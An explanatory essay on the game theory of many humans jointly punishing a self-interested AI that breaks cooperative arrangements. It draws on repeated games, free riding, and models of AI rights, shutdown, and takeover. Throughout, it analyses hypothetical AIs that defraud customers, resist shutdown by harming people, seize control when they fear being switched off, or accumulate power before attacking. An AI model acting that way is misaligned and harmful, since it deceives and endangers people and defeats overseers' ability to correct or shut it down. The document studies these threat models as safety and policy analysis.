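# Collective punishment of an AI defector by many humans

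## Why punishing an AI is a problem for a group

Collective punishment of an AI defector means that many people, firms and states act together to make an AI system worse off after it has broken a cooperative arrangement with humans for its own gain. An AI system might, for example, do purchasing, freight and bookkeeping for several thousand customers, keep the money it earns, and then start taking payment for work it doesn't do. By the time this becomes known, it has cheated a few hundred customers, and every customer, cheated or not, must decide whether to keep dealing with it. A firm that leaves has to find a more expensive or slower supplier and bears that loss alone. If enough firms leave, the AI loses more than it gained, and other AI systems in a similar position have a reason to keep their agreements. This deterrence benefits everyone, including the firms that stayed.

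Refusing to trade is a sanction, or punishment, because it leaves the defector worse off, and the punisher too to some degree. Cutting off computing power and shutting the system down are also sanctions. Some writers on AI safety argue that the prospect of sanctions could keep the peace between humans and self-interested AI systems. The models behind this argument, such as the one by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, usually treat humanity as one player with one set of payoffs and one decision to make, whereas the several thousand customers in the example each decide separately.

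### Repeated games and the folk theorem

The argument rests on the theory of repeated games, in which the same players face the same situation many times and can reward or punish earlier behavior in later rounds. *War and Peace*, Robert Aumann's Nobel lecture (2005), explains the theory with a game between two players, Rowena and Colin. Each year Rowena divides a sum either evenly, with 10 for each of them, or greedily, with 100 for herself and 1 for Colin. At the same moment, Colin chooses whether to accept the division or punish her, and if he punishes, both get nothing. If they play only once, Rowena does best to be greedy and Colin does best to accept his 1. If they play every year, Colin can threaten to punish Rowena every year from then on if she is greedy even once. In the AI version of the game, the AI takes Rowena's place, a customer takes Colin's, and the threat is a boycott.

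Whether it works depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payment of 10 next year is worth 9 today. Greed brings Rowena an extra 90 at once and costs her 10 in every later year, and the present value of that loss is

10(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 10δ/(1 − δ).

The loss reaches 90 only when δ is at least 0.9. In Aumann's terms, cooperation is impossible if a dollar next year is worth less than 90 cents today.

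The folk theorem generalises the example. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome in which nobody gets less than he could have guaranteed himself, because each can threaten to punish anyone who later departs from it. Such an outcome is an equilibrium, a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it, since permanent greed by Rowena and permanent acquiescence by Colin are also an equilibrium of the same repeated game.

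When Colin is a crowd, a partial boycott can fail to deter a moderately patient AI that a full boycott would deter. Suppose that a thousand customers together supply the AI's 10 a year, and that only 600 of them leave after it defects. The AI then loses 6 a year instead of 10, and the threat deters it only if δ is at least about 0.94. If only 100 leave, δ has to be at least about 0.99.

The calculation also assumes that everybody learns of the defection at once. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer notes that this assumption is common and asks what happens when news has to spread through a social network. Delay weakens a threat, as impatience does, because a punishment that starts two rounds late counts for only δ² as much. He and Catherine Moon ran experiments on random networks and found a sharp transition between complete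 cooperation and complete defection. If the same pattern holds for customers of an AI, a modest delay in the news could remove most of their deterrent, though the experiments concerned abstract players in simulated networks.

### Credible threats

The second weakness of Colin's threat is that he would rather not carry it out. Once Rowena has been greedy, he gets 0 a year by punishing her and 1 a year by acquiescing, and she can work that out in advance. A threat is credible if those who made it would still want to carry it out after the defection. The economist Reinhard Selten formalized this in 1975 by requiring the punishment to form an equilibrium in the rest of the game, in Sorin's (2023) words, "after any history of play".

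Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, proved that cooperation can survive this stricter test. Colin punishes only until greed is no longer profitable, which takes thirteen years if δ is 0.95. If he fails to punish, Rowena punishes him by dividing greedily. Aumann compares the arrangement to a motorist and a policeman. The motorist doesn't offer a bribe, and the policeman wouldn't take one, because the other might report him. Each also has to fear being reported for failing to report the other.

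The corresponding penalty for customers who stay with a cheating AI would be that it cheats them next. But an AI that wants to break a boycott has good reason to treat its remaining customers very well. The other customers would then have to impose the penalty themselves, by finding out who stayed and using their own resources to punish them.

Harsher punishments also tend to be less credible because they hurt the punishers more, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A punishment is severe enough if the target does better by cooperating than by defecting and being punished, and credible if the punishers do better by imposing it than by holding back. In the treaties he studies, countries punish a defector by withholding their own contributions to something they all want, and the more countries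 share that good, the more they lose by withholding. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the other countries went ahead without it. The comparison with boycotting an AI is imperfect because a boycott does not have to destroy anything the boycotters share, but they do give up a supplier they had chosen for its price or quality.

One remedy, which goes back to Thomas Schelling, is to commit to the punishment beforehand. The scientific background to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics illustrates the idea with a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows they will not retreat. Customers could sign a contract that imposes a heavy fine on any of them who trades with an AI after it is proven to have committed fraud. But someone has to write the contract and collect the fines, and like the punishment itself, this costs that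 person money while benefiting everyone.

### Who pays for deterrence

Economists call a good public when one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others and no one can be excluded from it. Deterrence of an AI has both properties. If the threat of a boycott keeps the AI honest, it is also honest with customers who would never have joined the boycott.

Public goods attract free riders, people who enjoy the good without contributing to it, such as a resident who relies on the police but evades the tax that pays for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* says to expect them when each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, he loses more by contributing than he gains from his own contribution, and his decision hardly affects whether others contribute. He can then reason that his own effort won't determine whether the good is produced,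 and that he will have it anyway if the others produce it. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail without him, but that in a group of a thousand, each person will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

However, free riding is not always the best response to what others do. Someone who would evade a police tax among millions of payers might join a local watch if there were no police. A large customer might stop dealing with a cheating AI when nobody else will, just to protect its own business.

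A second-order free rider cooperates but leaves the punishing to others. In a simple model from *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), every punisher contributes c to a common pool, then pays a further γ for each defector in the group to fine that defector a larger amount, β. A cooperator who pays c but never punishes saves γ per defector and still benefits from the good behaviour that the fines produce. In the AI case, the second-order free rider is a firm that honours its own contracts and helps pay for a fraud-monitoring service, but keeps buying from the AI that cheats. Punishers also risk retaliation, as *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) notes, and an AI that keeps its customers' books would have ways to retaliate.

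Coalition defection goes further than free riding, because some humans leave the group of punishers to deal with the AI, help it or defend it. For example, a government might offer data centres to a boycotted AI in return for cheap services. The boycott then loses a member, as it does with a free rider, but the AI also gains resources that the boycott was meant to deny it.

The ordinary notion of equilibrium does not cover this danger, because it considers only players who deviate alone. In 1959 Aumann defined a stricter notion, strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by deviating together. Peace with the AI is not a strong equilibrium if the AI and some of its customers can find an arrangement they all prefer. In the game above, the AI makes an extra 90 by being greedy, and it could spend part of that on the few customers whose leaving would hurt it most.

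The 2025 paper on non-participants is only loosely relevant here. Its players can opt out of the common project, and their absence may help or harm what the others produce. Costly punishment survives under a narrower range of conditions when their absence does harm than when it has no effect. In the model, players who opt out don't make deals with the defectors. Humans who did make such deals would presumably do more damage.

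### Three ways in which sanctions combine

How much one person's decision matters depends on how separate sanctions add up to a total. Economists had traditionally taken the supply of a public good to be the sum of what individuals provide. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside it. If x₁, …, xₙ are the individual contributions, the total may be

- their sum, x₁ + … + xₙ;
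- the smallest of them, min(x₁, …, xₙ), the weakest-link rule;
- the largest of them, max(x₁, …, xₙ), the best-shot rule.

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applies the same division to global public goods, calling the three types aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates the three rules with city defences: a wall whose strength depends on everyone's labour, a wall only as good as its lowest point, and several walls of which only the highest matters.

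A trade boycott follows the sum rule, since every firm that leaves takes some revenue with it. In Varian's model, only the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost contributes under this rule, and the others free ride. Adding more identical actors leaves their total effort unchanged, even though the best amount for the group rises. A boycott is even harder to supply in one respect, because a keen firm can withdraw only its own trade and so cannot make up for the rest. Firms that give up a cheap AI may also lose business to rivals that keep it. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods describes the same effect in pollution control, where cuts by one group of countries shift production and emissions to another.

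Good design can offset some of this. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply. The sanctions applied once a quorum had signed, so no country had to act before it knew that enough others would. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book, accepts that the sanctions mattered but adds that cheap substitutes for the chemicals existed. Customers without a good substitute for the AI would find a similar agreement much harder to keep.

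When an AI has copies running in many countries and any surviving copy can carry on, sanctions follow the weakest-link rule, so one country's refusal is enough to make the joint punishment fail. This reduces the temptation to free ride, because a country that holds out spoils the result for itself too, and Hirshleifer accordingly found that the shortfall in collective effort is mildest under this rule. The punishment can still fail, however. Varian points out that many equilibria exist, including one in which nobody acts because nobody else does, and that the actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost limits what the group can achieve. The more countries are involved, the more likely it is that one finds shutdown very expensive or has been promised something for refusing.

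Eradicating smallpox also required every country to take part. Barrett's chapter puts the additional cost at about $100 million and the savings at about $1.35 billion a year, yet the campaign nearly failed. Some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease, so richer ones had to help pay.

The best-shot rule applies when one actor's sanction is enough, as when any one of several data-centre operators could disable the AI. Each may wait for another to take the loss, and Hirshleifer expected undersupply to be worst under this rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the three rules on groups of players in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. The results strongly confirmed that free riding is greatest under best shot and least under weakest link.

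If only one owner can switch the AI off, he doesn't have to wait for anyone else, and the one-player assumption is nearly true. Whether he acts then depends on a comparison that Barrett's chapter makes for countries. Let C be the cost of supplying a good and B₁ the benefit to the actor who gains most from it. If B₁ exceeds C, that actor will probably supply the good without help, as the United States did with polio vaccines. If C lies between B₁ and the combined benefit to everyone, the good is worth having but needs joint funding. An owner who lives off the AI's earnings may well be in the second case, and the cheated customers would have to compensate him before he had any reason to switch it off.

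How large the collective problem is therefore depends on which rule holds, and the rule can change during a conflict. One company might be able to switch off an AI on Monday, but if the AI has copies on servers in thirty countries by Friday, thirty governments have to agree to shut it down. Under what conditions can many separate humans make the same threat that a united humanity could?

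## A human–AI game in which humanity is one player

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model relations between humans and advanced AI as a two-player game. They use it to argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, because an AI with something to lose has a reason to stay peaceful. The argument covers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can predict what others will do and plan around it, and are moderately powerful, so that fighting humanity would be risky but not hopeless.

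### Why both sides attack

The model starts from current law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. The company may retrain or delete it, and courts and police protect that right. Salib and Goldstein call this the state of nature because the AI has no legal protection. Each player can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. In the table below, the AI's payoff comes first.

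| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans, because the payoffs are symmetrical. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

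Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it depends on assumptions about war. A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used, but fighting destroys some of them, and it destroys more when both sides attack. Attacking also has to be better than waiting and defending. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. For example, if an AI needed people to run its power stations, so that seizing the world without them brought it only 2,500, it would do better to ignore humans who ignored it. If humans depended on the AI to the same degree, peace would be an equilibrium without any change in the law.

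Threatening an AI with punishment deters it only if it can avoid the punishment by cooperating. In the state of nature, the AI expects humans to shut it down however it behaves, so it has nothing more to lose by misbehaving. Salib and Goldstein therefore reject the idea of simply imposing legal duties on it.

A right against deletion would give the AI a little to lose. In one version of the game, the law requires humans to leave an obedient AI 1,500, and they keep 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer exploiting it to ignoring it. This peace is fragile for two reasons. First, if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 rather than 5,000, humans would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to keep it obedient. They would have at most 2,999 left, less than the 3,000 they get when both sides ignore each other. Second, the right is a pure transfer from humans to the AI, so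 humans would gain by withdrawing it later, and the AI can foresee that.

### How contracts change the game

Contracts differ from such transfers because both parties gain. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a seller who values some goods at 1 and a buyer who values them at 6. At a price of 3, each comes out with 3. Without a court, though, each does best by taking what the other offers and giving nothing in return, so they don't trade. If a court makes whoever breaks the contract pay damages and costs, the payoff from cheating falls to 2, and both prefer to honor the contract. An AI with the right to contract could similarly exchange a new vaccine for computing power.

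A single trade is worth very little beside the 5,000 from a successful attack, but trades can continue and an attack ends them. At 3 per trade, the total passes 5,000 after 1,667 trades. The choice between attacking and trading then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

Each player now does best by trading if the other trades, but still does best by attacking if the other attacks. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. It has two equilibria, peaceful trade and mutual attack, and the players have to settle on the same one.

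The total of 5,000 leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general only mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the players are patient enough. With a discount factor of δ per trade, even an endless series of trades is worth no more than 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. A less patient AI would prefer to attack however long the trading could go on. The patience required depends on how often they trade. With one trade a day, the AI has to value next year's income at least about 80% as much as this year's, and with one trade a year, at least 99.94% as much.

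The AI must also believe that humans will go on trading. Let V be the value of all future trade and p the probability, in the AI's estimate, that humans will not attack. Trading gives it pV on average, and attacking gives it 5000p + 1000(1 − p). Trading is at least as good if

p ≥ 1000 / (V − 4000).

When V is just above 5,000, the AI has to be almost certain of peace. At 6,000 it needs a probability of 50%, and at 10,000 about 17%. Salib and Goldstein say that two standard criteria for choosing between equilibria, payoff dominance and risk dominance, both favor cooperation in their model. Risk dominance picks the move that does better when a player thinks the other is equally likely to make either move. It favors trade only when V is above 6,000, which takes 2,000 trades rather than 1,667. Their conclusion holds if trade is as valuable as they expect, but it could fail if trade is worth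 less.

### Two players of very different kinds

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that there are many humans and may be several advanced AIs, but they treat each side as one player because classic models of war treat a state that way. They suggest that this may not be a simplification for the AI, since millions of copies of one system would act as a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. They add that the first such system might also draw investment away from rivals.

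They make no similar case for humans, so the simplification favors the human side much more. The copies of the AI may be able to act on one plan from the start, while humans have to find out what happened, agree on a response and divide the burden. The comparison with states helps only a little, because a state's government can tax its citizens and order an army to fight, and humanity has no such government. Replacing humanity with one company or country would make the human player more realistic, but it would leave out everyone whose help that player needs.

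The payoffs depend on that help, since the AI's payoff from attacking falls from 5,000 to 1,000 only if enough humans fight back. Salib and Goldstein expect a broad coalition to retaliate even against an AI that killed only one executive. If an AI resisted shutdown by harming its owner's chief executive, they write, "a broad swath of humans, including government actors, would almost certainly intervene" for the company. They have good reason to expect government support, since police and courts routinely enforce an owner's property rights, but they don't explain how the rest of the coalition would form or who would bear the burden of fighting.

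In the state of nature, the prospect of a coalition makes war more dangerous. The company benefits from shutting down its AI, but the AI has a reason to disable everyone who might help the company, possibly all of humanity. If other people could credibly promise to stay out, the AI might fight only its owner. Once the AI has rights and income, the same coalition can deter it, as long as the coalition acts only against an AI that has attacked.

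The value of future trade also depends on how humans respond as a group. In the model, an attack ends all trade because the AI has only one trading partner. A real AI could attack some people and keep trading with others. Suppose trade with everyone is worth 6,000 to the AI. One small, defenceless country accounts for 120 of that trade and holds resources worth 500, a tenth of what the AI could seize. The AI would gain 380 by attacking that country alone. Customers elsewhere could cancel this gain by permanently withdrawing only about 6.5% of the remaining trade, but each customer who joined the boycott would give up a useful supplier because of an attack on strangers.

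A divided humanity might still get peace, but on worse terms. To show why both sides might prefer a settlement, Salib and Goldstein describe a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% of the original resources from war, so each prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than that. If disunity cut the humans' chance of winning to 20%, the AI could expect 64% from war and humans 16%. A peaceful division could still be better for both, but the AI could insist on at least 64%.

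### Law as a substitute for unity

Salib and Goldstein's best answer to the problem that humanity is many people, not one player, is that law already coordinates them. Lawyers, judges, police and even soldiers enforce the existing rules by default, and each expects the others to do so. Someone who refuses alone risks a penalty and usually changes nothing. On this view, millions of people can respond consistently to an AI without meeting to decide how. Salib and Goldstein also cite legal scholars who regard such coordination as the main function of law.

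Lawsuits work well against an AI that takes payment from a few hundred customers for work it doesn't do. If the AI can own property and the courts can hear claims against it, each cheated customer has a private reason to sue, because he receives the damages. The court can take the money from the AI's account, so nobody has to organize a boycott, and satisfied customers can keep using the AI. Taxpayers have already paid for the court, which theorists call pool punishment. Penalties can also vary with the offence, from a small fine for a small breach to a ban from a line of business, as when a crooked lawyer is disbarred. For ordinary fraud within one country, this removes most of the difficulty of collective punishment.

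Salib and Goldstein want to bar AIs from improving their own capabilities without human oversight, and perhaps from investing in weapons or political influence. Because many violations will do no immediate harm, they propose penalties based on how far a violation helped the AI to become ungovernable. Without immediate harm, there may also be no victim with a reason to sue, so a public authority has to find the violation. To help the authority, they suggest requiring AIs to disclose information, keep records of how they use computing power and share copies of their internal parameters.

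Salib and Goldstein concede that courts cannot enforce peace itself. An AI and a company could sign a contract not to harm each other, but if the AI broke it by disabling humanity, no court would be left to hear the case. More generally, nobody can credibly contract not to destroy the institutions that enforce contracts. In their model, the loss of trade and the risk of defeat deter an AI from an all-out attack.

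The model covers broken sales contracts and all-out war but nothing in between, where many serious breaches would fall. An AI might defraud people in twenty countries and keep its money and servers in a twenty-first, whose government likes the income. Courts in the twenty could rule against it, but other governments and data-centre operators would have to enforce the rulings, and each would have something to lose by doing so. Salib and Goldstein consider the view, common among realists in international relations, that law has little force without a world government to enforce it. They reply that AI companies, their users and the police are all subject to domestic law. This is a fair reply for disputes inside a country, but it is weak when an AI can move between countries.

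Law also coordinates people on existing rules, which may be the wrong ones in an emergency. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that coordinated legal change is slow, costly and unlikely to arise spontaneously when it is needed. Yet when they ask whether AI rights might be hard to take back, they answer that humans would probably unite after a frightening attack and that the rights would not stand in the way. These two expectations are hard to reconcile. If an AI legally owns a data centre, police who follow the law by default will protect the building until a court or legislature tells them otherwise. Salib and Goldstein observe that after terrible crimes people are usually too willing to disregard the rights of the accused. This suggests that people would demand punishment, but it doesn't show that they would accept what they would lose by carrying it out. The law could remove some of the delay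 in advance, and Salib and Goldstein suggest making an AI's rights conditional on its not building up the means to harm humans.

Technical measures could reduce the number of decisions people have to make in a crisis. Salib and Goldstein discuss a global "kill switch", a set of linked procedures for shutting down every copy of a dangerous AI. Even a switch that stopped only one attack in five, leaving the AI with nothing in those cases, would reduce the AI's average payoff from attacking unprepared humans from 5,000 to 4,000. Salib and Goldstein also discuss a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might harm an AI far more than it harmed people. But companies and governments would have to agree on either system and pay for it beforehand.

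### Threats that people would carry out for their own sake

Some responses to a defecting AI may not require an agreement. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) begins with a game in which humans again act as one player, then looks at what protects them when they can no longer impose sanctions. The AI in the first game wants zinc to make paperclips and does not care about human welfare. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, humans decide whether to punish it.

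The AI gets E_a from trade, S_a from unpunished theft and −P_a from punished theft, with S_a > E_a > −P_a. Humans lose H_h if they leave the theft unpunished and C_h if they recover the zinc and punish the AI. They will punish when C_h is smaller than H_h, and an AI that foresees this will buy the zinc. The threat is credible because one player, acting through a government, both suffers the loss and pays for the punishment. If many victims share the loss, their total loss can exceed C_h even though no single victim's loss does. They would then have to fund the punishment jointly, as in Barrett's comparison.

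Thompson then assumes a superintelligence too strong to punish. If it has rivals, people can switch to one when it takes too much. If it has none, it may still leave people enough to stay productive, for the same reason that a ruler who wants to keep collecting taxes doesn't ruin the taxpayers. In his bleakest case, the superintelligence has no lasting stake in humanity, and people threaten to produce only what they need to survive. It cannot steal goods that nobody has made, so it has to pay for them in advance. Thompson bases this case on Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

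He writes as if threatening to withhold production were a joint decision by humanity, but individuals can choose on their own to move away or produce less. A miner who expects a superintelligence to take everything beyond what he needs to survive has little reason to mine more than that, whatever other miners do. Such threats are easier to believe than a boycott because carrying them out is in each person's own interest.

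Each of the later cases also leaves humans worse off than the one before, as Thompson acknowledges, and all of them assume that the superintelligence wants something people produce. Individual withdrawal does little to deter selective theft. If an AI robs only one miner and he stops working, the AI loses only his future output, so it will still rob him if what he has now is worth more to it than everything he would later produce.

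### When the fear of shutdown causes the conflict

A threat to shut an AI down can make it more aggressive if it doesn't trust humans to spare it when it cooperates. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows this with a model that represents humans by a single probability. The AI earns a reward r each period. While it cooperates, humans permanently shut it down with probability p each period. It can instead seize control at a one-time cost C, after which no one can shut it down.

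With discount factor δ, cooperation is worth

r / (1 − δ(1 − p)),

and seizing control at once is worth δr/(1 − δ) − C. If δ is 0.99 and p is 1%, cooperation is worth about 50r and seizing control 99r − C. The AI rebels unless that costs it about 49r or more. If p were 0.1%, cooperation would be worth about 91r, and a cost of about 8r would be enough to prevent rebellion. Shutdown is a danger only to an AI that cooperates in this model, so a higher probability of shutdown gives the AI more reason to rebel. Saklakov concludes that when an AI would lose nothing by rebelling, no stable peace is possible, because humans who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first.

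Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so humans cannot retaliate. Suppose instead that humans defeat the takeover with probability f and then shut the AI down. Ignoring C, seizing control is then worth 99r(1 − f). To deter the AI, humans need about a 49% chance of defeating it when p is 1%, but only about 8% when p is 0.1%. A much weaker joint response is therefore enough if humans can be trusted to leave cooperative AIs alone.

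Fragmentation can hurt humans in two ways. It can raise the AI's risk of being shut down. If ten overseers can each shut the AI down, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in a given period, the AI faces a risk of about 1%. Many separate groups may also find it harder to defeat a takeover together. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would help reduce the shutdown risk by making arbitrary shutdown unlawful, although the AI would still have to believe that every overseer will obey the law. Saklakov discusses several human groups only in general terms and leaves the formal analysis to later work.

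### An AI that nobody can punish

The AI-safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that humans could not punish a superintelligence. If they are right, it makes no difference whether humans are united, because even a boycott by every person on Earth would not deter an AI that needed nothing from them and could defeat them all without risk.

Salib and Goldstein accept this for what they call high-power systems. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are high-power, they write, "We are dead either way." Their case for rights covers only moderately powerful systems, but they think that group is large. An AI would fall outside it only if it could win quickly and with little loss, before people could destroy the resources it wanted, and had no use for human work.

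Even an AI that is better than people at everything might have a use for them. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to find prime numbers and is short of computing power. It could use robots to maintain its servers, but controlling them would take computing power it could spend on finding primes, so it might pay people to do the maintenance. The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy too. Even if the argument holds, mainly the people whose work the AI wants would have bargaining power. If the AI needs fifty thousand technicians, they can threaten to strike, but everyone else depends on their willingness to do so.

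Rights might also help a moderately powerful AI become a high-power one. It could trade peacefully, spend its earnings to make itself stronger, and attack once nobody could punish it. Salib and Goldstein recognize this risk, so they want to restrict AI self-improvement and invest in human defences. Their peaceful equilibrium requires trade with no fixed end date. If both sides knew roughly when the AI would become too strong to punish, humans would have a reason to attack before then, and the AI could anticipate this.

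At the other extreme, a weak AI poses no collective problem, because its owner can switch it off alone. Human unity matters for systems between these extremes, and it also affects how powerful an AI must be before humans can't punish it. Salib and Goldstein note that peace depends on how the AI's abilities compare with humans'. An AI might be able to defeat any single country but lose to twenty that fought together. Unless the twenty unite to punish it, Yudkowsky and Soares's objection applies to each of them separately, even though the AI is far from all-powerful.

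## What changes when the punisher is split into many

How many people have to join a punishment depends on what the AI gains by defecting and how much each of them can take away from it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an AI deals with n = 1,000 humans and gains g = 3,000 once by breaking its agreement with them. Each human can then cost it ℓ = 1 per round, from the next round onward and for ever. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, one punisher costs the AI

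δℓ/(1 − δ) = 9

in present value, so m punishers cost it 9m. The participation threshold m*, the smallest number of punishers that makes defection unprofitable, is

m* = g(1 − δ)/(δℓ),

rounded up. Here 3,000/9 is 333.3, so m* is 334. All 1,000 humans together could take away 9,000, three times as much as they need to.

### How often one person's choice matters

Suppose each person decides in advance whether to prepare for a boycott, for example by keeping a second supplier under contract. Preparing costs k. The AI sees how many people have prepared and then decides whether to defect. Peace is worth v to each person, prepared or not. A person is pivotal, meaning their decision changes the outcome, only if exactly 333 others have prepared. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of being pivotal times v is greater than k.

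If everyone expects all 1,000 to prepare, each person gains k by staying out, because the other 999 would still deter the AI. If exactly 334 prepare and v is greater than k, none of them wants to drop out, because the AI would then defect. This is an equilibrium, but somebody has to choose the 334, and everyone would rather be among the other 666. Nobody preparing is also an equilibrium, since a lone volunteer would lose k without deterring the AI.

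With no way of choosing the 334, people might each prepare independently with the same probability:

| Probability that each person prepares | Chance that the AI is deterred | Chance that a given person is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 1% | about 0.2% |
| 1/3 | about 49% | about 2.7% |
| 0.40 | almost 100% | about 2 in a million |

If each person's probability of preparing falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the deterrent almost disappears. A person is most likely to be pivotal when that probability is one third, and even then preparing is worthwhile only if they value peace at about 37 times what they give up by preparing, k. Suppose each of the 1,000 people values peace at 20k. Together they would gain 20,000k from peace and could secure it by giving up a total of 334k, yet each would do better not to prepare at any of these probabilities.

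Higher stakes help deterrence, but the outcome also depends on how likely people are to prepare at the start. If peace is worth about 500 times what a person gives up to prepare, that person is indifferent about preparing when the others prepare with probability 0.30 or 0.37. Deterrence almost always fails at 0.30 and succeeds about 99% of the time at 0.37. A population that starts slightly below 0.30 drifts toward nobody preparing, because preparing is no longer worthwhile, while one that starts slightly above 0.30 climbs toward 0.37.

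Deterrence is much easier with fewer, larger punishers. If ten firms can each reduce the AI's payoff by 100 per round, four are enough to deter it. A firm can then be pivotal with a probability of up to 27%, so peace has to be worth only 3.7 times what a firm loses by punishing. Ten data-centre operators might therefore deter an AI that a thousand small customers would not, even if both groups can do the same total damage. All these figures assume that people decide separately, whereas most of the theory of costly punishment is about what people can do when they watch one another.

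### Why large groups find reciprocity harder

In a two-player game, stopping cooperation hurts only the player who defected, but in a larger group it also hurts everyone who cooperated. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson studied this problem in 1988 with a repeated prisoner's dilemma played by a whole group. Their reciprocators cooperate if enough of the other members cooperated in the previous round. Defectors exploit reciprocators who tolerate a few of them, while reciprocators who tolerate none stop cooperating as soon as one member defects, and so prosper only in groups made up entirely of their own kind. If these intolerant reciprocators are half of the population and groups form at random, one of them finds such a group half the time when groups have two members, but only one time in 512 when groups have ten. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), these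 models predict that natural selection is unlikely to favor cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are very closely related.

The result assumes that members cannot target their punishment at a particular defector. A customer who stops buying from an AI does target that AI, so the result doesn't rule out a boycott. It does apply to the firms' agreement to boycott the AI if each firm's only response to another firm breaking the agreement is to stop boycotting too.

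Firms may not know that anyone has cheated. Edward Green in 1980 and Hamid Sabourian in 1990 studied large, anonymous groups whose members see only a total that also varies at random, such as a market price. As the number of players grows, their behavior approaches what they would do if they played only once, since one player's conduct hardly affects what the others see. Suppose the boycotters can observe only the AI's revenue and agree to end the boycott if it rises above a certain level. If revenue never fluctuated, one firm's cheating would show up as one extra unit. If it fluctuates with a standard deviation of 20 units, that cheating raises the chance of the boycott collapsing by at most about 2 percentage points. The collapse would have to cost a firm at least about 50 times what it saves by cheating to deter it.

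Michihiro Kandori (1992) considered a community whose members meet in pairs at random and see only their own encounters. Anyone who meets a cheat then cheats everyone he meets later, and his victims do the same, until cooperation collapses everywhere. Fear of this collapse can prevent the first act of cheating if the players are patient enough and a victim would rather cheat others than keep cooperating to contain the collapse. But the number of people involved can at most double each round, so cheating takes at least ten rounds to spread to 1,000 people. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a loss ten rounds away counts for about 35% of its size. A single mistake also ends cooperation for the whole community, including people who never cheated.

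Kandori found a much better arrangement, in which each person carries a label that partners can read. A person gets a bad label for breaking the rules or for failing to punish someone who has a bad label. Others can then direct their punishment at people with bad labels, and cooperation no longer depends on the size of the community. An AI's customers could be labelled in a public register of firms that have kept trading with the AI, though somebody would have to run the register and keep it accurate.

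### Punishing people who do not punish

Under Kandori's labels, failing to punish is itself an offence. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin had used the same idea in 1986 to extend the folk theorem to games with discounting and any number of players. When a player departs from the agreed conduct, the others hold his payoff down for a fixed number of rounds. A player who refuses to join in becomes the next target, and those who took part receive a small reward afterwards. Players who are patient enough will then carry out the punishment, so the threat is credible in Selten's sense.

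The proof assumes that everyone sees what everyone else does. With three or more players, it also requires their interests to differ enough for the group to reward one of them without rewarding the others equally. This condition fails in an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, where three players each choose one of two options, and all get 1 if all three choices match and 0 if they don't. Any two players could hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they would also get 0. No credible threat can push the average payoff below 1/4. Customers who all gain equally from peace and lose equally from a boycott have a similar problem, so they need fines, payments or some other private consequence that they can apply to one firm at a time.

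In 1992 Boyd and Richerson returned to large groups with a model in which members could punish defectors specifically. They found two ways cooperation could survive. In the first, one member gains more from a cooperative group than he would lose by forcing all the others to cooperate. Some members will then punish, and they can coexist with members who cooperate only after being punished. Few customers of an AI would meet that condition. In the 1,000-human example, nobody can reach the threshold alone, however much they give up.

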